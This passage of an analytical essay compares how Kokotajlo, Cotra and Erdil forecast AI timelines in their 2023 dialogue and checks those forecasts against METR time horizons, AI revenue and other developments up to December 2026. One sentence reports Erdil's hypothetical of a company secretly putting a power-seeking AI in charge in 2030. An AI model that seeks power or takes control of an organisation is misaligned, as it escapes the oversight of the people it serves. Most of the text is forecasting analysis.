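The record on algorithmic progress supports Kokotajlo about trends. The measured rate was much faster than Cotra had assumed, so halving her rate would have made her forecast worse. But forecasting a date from a trend also requires choosing a threshold, which can be a guess even when the trend is solid. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo later led, had to choose one too. According to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's original model used the METR time horizon to set how much effective compute an automated coder would need. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time,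 that an AI completes half the time. By his own account, Kokotajlo reached his 2027 forecast by imagining the steps involved and doubling the time he expected them to take, so the case for leaving trends unadjusted doesn't apply to it.

Erdil's rule does not determine the multiplier, so it can justify a median of 26 years as easily as one of 40.

Later revisions suggest that Kokotajlo had allowed too little for delay and Erdil too much. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who worked with Kokotajlo on that scenario, recalled that Kokotajlo's median had moved somewhat later by the time they published it in 2025. The AI Futures Project's mid-2026 forecasts then moved slightly earlier. Erdil lowered his median from 40 years to 30 in a comment under the dialogue, and *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave about 20 in April 2025. This moved his median date from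 about 2063 to about 2045. These changes fit a correction of a few years better than a tripling, but they are changes in forecasts, and both men could still be wrong about the event.

### Erdil's doubts about the whole approach

Erdil's timelines were longer mostly because he was uncertain about compute-based models in general. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think something like Davidson's model had captured all or most of the relevant considerations. If he were certain of that, he would more or less agree with Cotra about remote work. If such models had missed something important, he saw no other clear path from current systems to general AI, and he would expect it to take as long as a technology that is possible but that nobody has a concrete plan to build.

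This gives his forecast a very long tail, with a one-third chance that automation takes more than 75 years and a one-fifth chance that it takes more than 175. Kokotajlo asked why a boring process of engineering should need another 30 years after 2030, rather than 3 or 300. Erdil said he was giving the betting odds he would accept based on intuition, though he found it implausible that the problem would remain unsolved after 300 years of progress in hardware and software.

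As a rough illustration, Erdil's forecast can be read as giving equal weight to Cotra's forecast and to one in which the models fail. Cotra gave about a 15% chance to Erdil's median scenario or anything slower, which would imply about an 85% chance within 40 years. For Erdil's overall chance to be 50%, the chance within 40 years if the models fail can be only about 15%. His tail then implies that the median in that case is more than 75 years away, which puts it around the start of the next century or later.

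He also distrusted arguments for wild conclusions in general. You can tell a compelling story about why energy use might rise a thousandfold in 20 years, and another about why it might not, and he found it hard to judge how convincing such stories should be. He compared this to the gamblers' rule that you should partly defer to the market's odds, because your own model has a good chance of being wrong. Kokotajlo replied that wildness is a poor guide to truth compared with models and debates.

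Erdil gave an example of how easily he could miss something. He had once considered Cotra's evolution anchor a solid upper limit on the training requirement, but later realized that it ignored a selection effect. Only creatures that evolution has produced can ask how much computation evolution needed, so our own history may have been unusually lucky. The correction turned out to be inconsequential, but he could not have known that before he noticed the problem.

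Cotra thought compute-based forecasting deserved more than 50% weight. It covers a wide range of possibilities, from agents built on language models to a simulation of evolution, and it was almost the only approach that had come close to predicting when AI would get interesting. She was impressed by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Erdil, who knew Moravec's work second-hand, understood that Moravec's 1988 book had predicted brain-level AI by about 2010. If it arrives in 2037, the wait will have been 49 years, more than twice the predicted 22.

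Cotra also argued that someone who began undecided between "more compute makes AI more interesting" and "AI stays boring until somebody has a deep insight" should by now strongly favor the first. Erdil answered that he too expected compute to make AI more interesting, even in worlds where it never leads to general AI. I can't rebut that reply, because an observation that both their views predict cannot favor either.

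### Transfer

Erdil and Cotra both treated transfer as evidence that could distinguish between their views. Transfer is the use of skills learned in one domain to become competent quickly in a very different one. Cotra's example was the human brain, which evolved for hunting antelope on the savannah but can also build rockets and run companies. Language models generalized further than skeptics had expected in 2020, but far less than the human brain does.

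This was an important part of why Erdil thought a bigger training run would not be enough. He expected the next decade's systems to be really good at some things but to have bizarre failures and lack competence in whole domains. He mentioned reports that GPT-4 could not play tic-tac-toe properly, although its training data could well have included the full solution, but admitted that the example was anecdotal. He was concerned that similar gaps would appear throughout the economy once companies tried to replace people, so AI could be valuable for a long time without being able to take over most jobs.

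Cotra also leaned slightly against strong transfer arriving within the next decade, which surprised Habryka. But as in 2022, she thought AI research could be automated without it. She compared a model trained on exactly the work developers wanted done to a grizzly bear, which is good at catching salmon because evolution gave it the instincts for it. Such a model would not learn very different skills the way a prehistoric child could learn to code. It could still speed up AI research enormously, and she expected systems with humanlike transfer to follow within a few years. She conceded that specialized systems might leave many awkward gaps, which is why she found Erdil's view plausible. Kokotajlo expected the same kind of crude, specialized system, but saw its crudeness as an advantage because it left a lot of room for improvement.

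Erdil did not expect an AI that could automate research but could not do the other work of running an AI company. He said that if one appeared, it might raise his probability of general AI in the near future only a little, or not at all. This disagreement is deeper than the one about transfer, because Cotra's forecast depends on automated research leading quickly to everything else.

Cotra suggested training a system to pick up new video games using only platformers, point-and-click adventures and visual novels, then giving it a first-person shooter, a genre it has never seen. The test was whether it could play decently after about an hour of subjective time. Erdil said that if he saw a system do this in 2025, he would probably update substantially toward Cotra's view. Cotra would have moved toward Kokotajlo's timelines if she saw extreme transfer succeed. Kokotajlo did not consider it a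 crux. He said he would change his mind if he found slower scenarios more plausible, and invited the others to describe one in which 2035 passes without general AI even though nobody has slowed its development.

Kokotajlo and Erdil later came up with another test over dinner. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't code, had many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He thought that within four years AI assistants would probably be able to build and run most of them, leaving him to design the experiments and interpret the results. By Kokotajlo's account, Erdil thought this probably would not happen within 15 years. Erdil would update toward Kokotajlo's position if it happened within four years, and Kokotajlo toward Erdil's if it didn't.

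## What the three predicted, and what happened by December 2026

By December 2026, none of the three median dates for remote work had arrived. Kokotajlo's is late 2027, Cotra's is 2036 and Erdil's is 2063. But all three forecasters also predicted what would happen before then, and some of those predictions can already be checked.

### Erdil's median world

In *AI Timelines*, Erdil described the future he thought most typical. Training runs would reach 1e28 to 1e30 FLOP in 5 to 10 years, after which a chip shortage would make further growth harder. AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, within five years. In ten years, a single AI company might earn about $30 billion a year. The AI industry would then look like the tech industry of 2023, valuable but not economically transformative.

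The gold medals came in July 2025, 20 months after the dialogue. Cotra pointed out in January 2026 that every model failed problem 6, which is usually the hardest, but Erdil had specified only a gold medal.

Revenue was even further ahead of his schedule. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $47 billion in May 2026. That figure is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so a fast-growing company can report it without having earned that much in any year. But Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 gave revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter alone, up about 47% on the second quarter, which was itself up about 144% on the first. Those growth rates imply about $33 billion for the first nine months. OpenAI was growing more slowly, and The Wall Street Journal put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the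 end of November. Revenue therefore reached Erdil's ten-year figure in less than three years.

Erdil's range for training compute can't be judged yet, because the five years don't end until late 2028. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argued that compute could keep growing at its existing rate until 2030, unless investors lost confidence, regulation tightened, or chips or energy ran short. Erdil's more contentious claim was that even a run of 1e30 FLOP would not produce a system that could substitute for people on most tasks. Cotra's "GPT-N" anchor requires about that much compute with 2020 methods, and methods have improved a lot since. If somebody trains a model with that much compute and it still can't substitute for people on most tasks, that will be strong evidence against the anchor.

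Kokotajlo asked what would go wrong if a company tried to use the AI systems of 2030 as engineers. Erdil thought they might lose coherence over long chains of thought, fail to debug complex code that ran too slowly, or have poor intuitions about which research directions were promising. He also expected nothing notable to happen if a company secretly put a power-seeking AI in charge in 2030, because the AI would not be capable enough to run the company.

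His doubts about coherence and debugging now look wrong, at least for software that is easy to test. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described giving agents two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 person-years. He estimated that the agents, working almost on their own, did 3 to 12 months of useful work. They wrote tests and kept fixing whatever failed, so a bad decision rarely ruined a project.

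The doubt about research intuition has held up better. Greenblatt also gave the agents a hard AI research problem, and they made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a bit over a week. They mostly tried small tweaks and were not very good at finding ideas or deciding which to pursue. He thought this kind of judgment was improving much more slowly than their other abilities. Wiblin found that models still struggled with messy work, such as managing a real shop or café.

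### What the METR time horizon shows

METR, the evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals, provides the best-known measurements of how long a task AI can handle, called the time horizon. In early 2025 the longest time horizon was about 40 minutes. By January 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours 49 minutes, and in February Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. According to Wiblin, the horizon doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months after that.

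The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. The task count is easier to interpret. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. By July 2026 the best models had reached the top of METR's scale, and METR could not produce harder standardized tasks fast enough.

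An AI with a 12-hour horizon cannot necessarily replace an employee for a day and a half. The people METR times are new to the code, and Wiblin thought an employee who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. The success rate at the horizon is 50% overall, but it also varies a lot between tasks. METR's rule of thumb is that a model always succeeds on a third of tasks of that length, sometimes succeeds on another third, and never succeeds on the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the middle group.

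The horizon also depends on the kind of task. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, Greenblatt estimated that it was about 20 times longer than METR's figure. For random tasks from an AI company's internal work, he thought it was two or three times shorter. The remote-work question covers 99% of remote jobs, so the areas where AI is weakest largely determine the answer.

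### Kokotajlo's six stages

Near the end of the dialogue, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in late 2026. All three then estimated the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027, first at the start of the scenario and then after each stage, assuming events had followed the scenario up to that point.

| Stage and date in the scenario | What happens | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
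|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The dialogue takes place | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024 | A model better than GPT-4 reads screenshots and produces keystrokes, mouse clicks and images | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. Third quarter of 2024 | Further training turns it into a general assistant that works in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025 | A bigger model plays board games and some video games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
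| 4. Third quarter of 2025 | A model keeps learning from customers' tasks, millions treat it as a coworker, and some claim that it has doubled researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026 | The next model does basically all of its developer's AI research while people watch | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Third quarter of 2026 | Superintelligent AGI exists | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The scenario was a thought experiment to find out which events would change people's minds. Kokotajlo clarified in early 2025 that it was not his median prediction, which was AGI in 2027.

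The three agreed more than the table suggests. When their probabilities are converted to odds, Kokotajlo's odds rise 9-fold between the start and stage four, Cotra's 12-fold and Erdil's about 7-fold. They started far apart but thought the same events would be roughly equally strong evidence.

This agreement ends at stage five, where Erdil's odds rise 44-fold while the others' roughly double. He had read "basically doing all the work by itself" to mean the AI was running the whole company, and he thought any system that could do that would already be AGI. Cotra pointed out that people still acted as managers in the scenario. Erdil replied that if the AI did only the research, his estimate would be far below 95%. So most of the jump came from an ambiguous sentence. Cotra found stage three ambiguous too, because playing a new game is much less impressive if the developer trained the model on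 many similar ones.

In 2026 Kokotajlo returned to the discussion and said the world had roughly reached stage four, a few months late. The main thing missing was true continual learning, although companies were updating their models about once a month. Another participant objected that few people outside programming let AI handle their errands, and Kokotajlo agreed that stage three was also a defensible answer.

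One reply proposed multiplying the waiting times by 1.7. That puts stage two in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI's o3 made agents popular, and stage three in late 2025, when programmers began to trust agents to write code without reviewing all of it. Stage four would fall in the last quarter of 2026. If the same factor continued to hold, stage five would come around September 2027 and stage six in mid-2028. But a rule based on a few vaguely defined events is weak evidence for either date.

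By December 2026, stages one to three had occurred, stage four had partly occurred, and stage five had not. Decrypt reported in October that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. Erdil had warned in the dialogue that the stages were too vague for anyone to settle whether they had happened, and he later said that this prediction, unlike many of his others, had come true.

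### The test agreed over dinner

Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on a test with clearer terms, which is whether AI can stand in for the engineers who would build and run Kokotajlo's experiments. He had in mind tests for dangerous capabilities and simple studies of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. Kokotajlo wins if this happens by November 2027, while Erdil thought it probably would not happen before late 2038.

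Greenblatt was trying to automate similar projects in early 2026. His agents could complete relatively straightforward tasks that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, and he expected that they would soon often manage many weeks of well-specified safety research. The biggest obstacle was the agents' poor judgment. They made somewhat bad choices and mistook poor results for good ones. Poor judgment matters less in the test, because Kokotajlo handles the design and interpretation.

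But Greenblatt is a programmer who wrote his own software for coordinating the agents, and Kokotajlo doesn't code. The test also requires most of Kokotajlo's ideas to work. With a year left, he looks likely to win.

### How their forecasts moved

Since 2023 the three have mostly given dates for different milestones, which makes their later medians hard to compare.

| When | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
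|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2027 |
| Early 2025 | Erdil | Automation of remote jobs | about 2055 |
| April 2025 | Erdil | Full automation of remote work | about 2045 |
| Later in 2025 | Kokotajlo | Superintelligence | 2029 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| 2026 | Cotra | AI research parity | early 2030 |
| 2026 | Cotra | AI production parity | mid-2032 |

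Around the time of the dialogue, Cotra was funding new benchmarks with tasks that took experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected AI to master them in two to three years. In an early 2025 comment under the dialogue, she wrote that it looked more like 1 to 1.5 years and that her timelines had become substantially shorter. A reader objected that on one of these benchmarks, which tested computer security, models still failed almost every task that had taken people more than 40 minutes. Others replied that those times came from the fastest professional teams, so an ordinary expert would need longer.

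Personal assistants had disappointed Cotra again. She had expected a product that could book flights, reserve restaurants and do simple shopping to arrive before any AI could handle coding tasks longer than an hour. Skeptics, including the journalist Timothy B. Lee and the newsletter AI Snake Oil, had told her that people would not use AI for much because it was too unreliable. She had dismissed this, but it now matched her own experience. She told Kokotajlo that if the assistants had arrived along with the faster benchmark progress, her timelines would be the same as his. He replied that he had never expected really useful assistants more than a year or two before superintelligence.

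In a December 2024 forecasting survey, Cotra overestimated the next year's progress on nearly every benchmark but underestimated revenue. She predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualized revenue of $17 billion a year later, and the survey's organizers put the actual figure at $30.5 billion. For December 2026 she predicted $110 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, plus OpenAI's annualized revenue in November, already comes to $118 billion without xAI.

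Cotra also predicted in January 2026 that the METR time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. About a month later, after the Opus 4.6 result, she withdrew that forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence. She instead expected more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. She argued that very long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, so agents that can work reliably for two weeks might divide up a project of almost any size. She doubted that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

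One of her more cautious predictions was also wrong. She was about 80% confident that at the end of 2026 AI still couldn't write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science, but in May an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. Some other forecasters, including people with shorter timelines than hers, thought 10% was a bit high. After Opus 4.6 it seemed about right to her again, though she still thought automation was much more likely in the following three to five years.

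Later in 2026, on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separated several thresholds that people often call automation. AI reaches "adequacy" in a field when it can make any progress without people. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow the field down more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed the field up. She thought AI research was very close to adequacy. Redwood Research gives her medians for parity as early 2030 in AI research and mid-2032 in AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants. Greenblatt's medians for similar milestones were early 2031 and late 2034.

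In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagreed about when AI could maintain and expand itself without any people. Cotra thought this would more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee's median was 50 years, because he had watched delivery robots and self-driving cars spread much more slowly than their early demonstrations suggested. Cotra thought robots were limited more by their lack of intelligence than by their bodies, so she expected better AI to remove much of the delay.

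**Kokotajlo.** In early 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still 2027. AI had improved faster than he expected on the benchmarks he cared about, but companies were releasing large new models more slowly than he expected. He expected that by the end of the year AI would do extremely well on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering problems, and would write research papers that were buggy and mostly unimportant. He thought it would take about two more years for AI to do such research reliably. His RE-Bench prediction came true, as the best models were scoring above METR's strong reference solutions by January 2026.

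Later in 2025, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of superintelligence was 2029. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him that year, reported that this was partly because of a METR study in which AI assistants seemed to slow experienced programmers down. He also gave a 10–20% chance that progress would stall for a long time.

He then began to forecast an "automated coder". The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026. An automated coder is an easier milestone than the automation of remote work, so his forecast had slipped by more than the one year between 2027 and 2028.

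The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from the summer, moved slightly earlier again and added a simpler method. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then

$$5 \times \log_2\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

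which leads to the spring of 2028. The answer depends a lot on the current uplift, which nobody has measured well. A survey of Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4, and using that figure shortens the wait to about 13 months. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its method underestimated the effect. With 1.04 the wait is about 44 months, which leads to early 2030.

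Kokotajlo also compared events with *AI 2027*, the scenario his group had published in 2025. He thought progress was running at about 75% of the scenario's pace. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at that pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. He found it reassuring that several methods gave similar dates, but he chose the inputs to all of them himself. The group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased toward its existing views. These forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it.

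Erdil shortened his median timeline from 40 years to 30 in early 2025, citing revenue in particular. AI's mathematical ability and revenue had both grown two or three times faster than he expected. He did not shorten his timeline by the same factor because coherence over long tasks and the ability to act independently, which he considered more important for replacing workers, were still improving at about the rate he had predicted. His reasoning was reasonable at the time, but the METR time horizon then rose from 40 minutes to about 12 hours in roughly a year, which weakens it.

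In his April 2025 article for Epoch AI, Erdil wrote that most people would consider even his new median of about 20 years aggressive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything in two or three years, while economists such as William Nordhaus thought transformative AI could be more than a century away.

When Kokotajlo announced stage four in 2026, someone replied that the dialogue's numbers would now imply a 90% chance of AGI within about two and a half years for Kokotajlo, 75% for Cotra and 30% for Erdil, but suspected that all three actually gave lower chances. Erdil confirmed that he did, and concluded that he must have imagined something more impressive when he gave the 30%. He said his 2023 predictions had been consistently too pessimistic about the pace of progress because he had allowed for a possible bottleneck in scaling.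 The world of 2026 looked to him like the 75th to 80th percentile of what he had expected in 2023, and he would have needed at least the 90th to raise his estimate from 6% to 30%.
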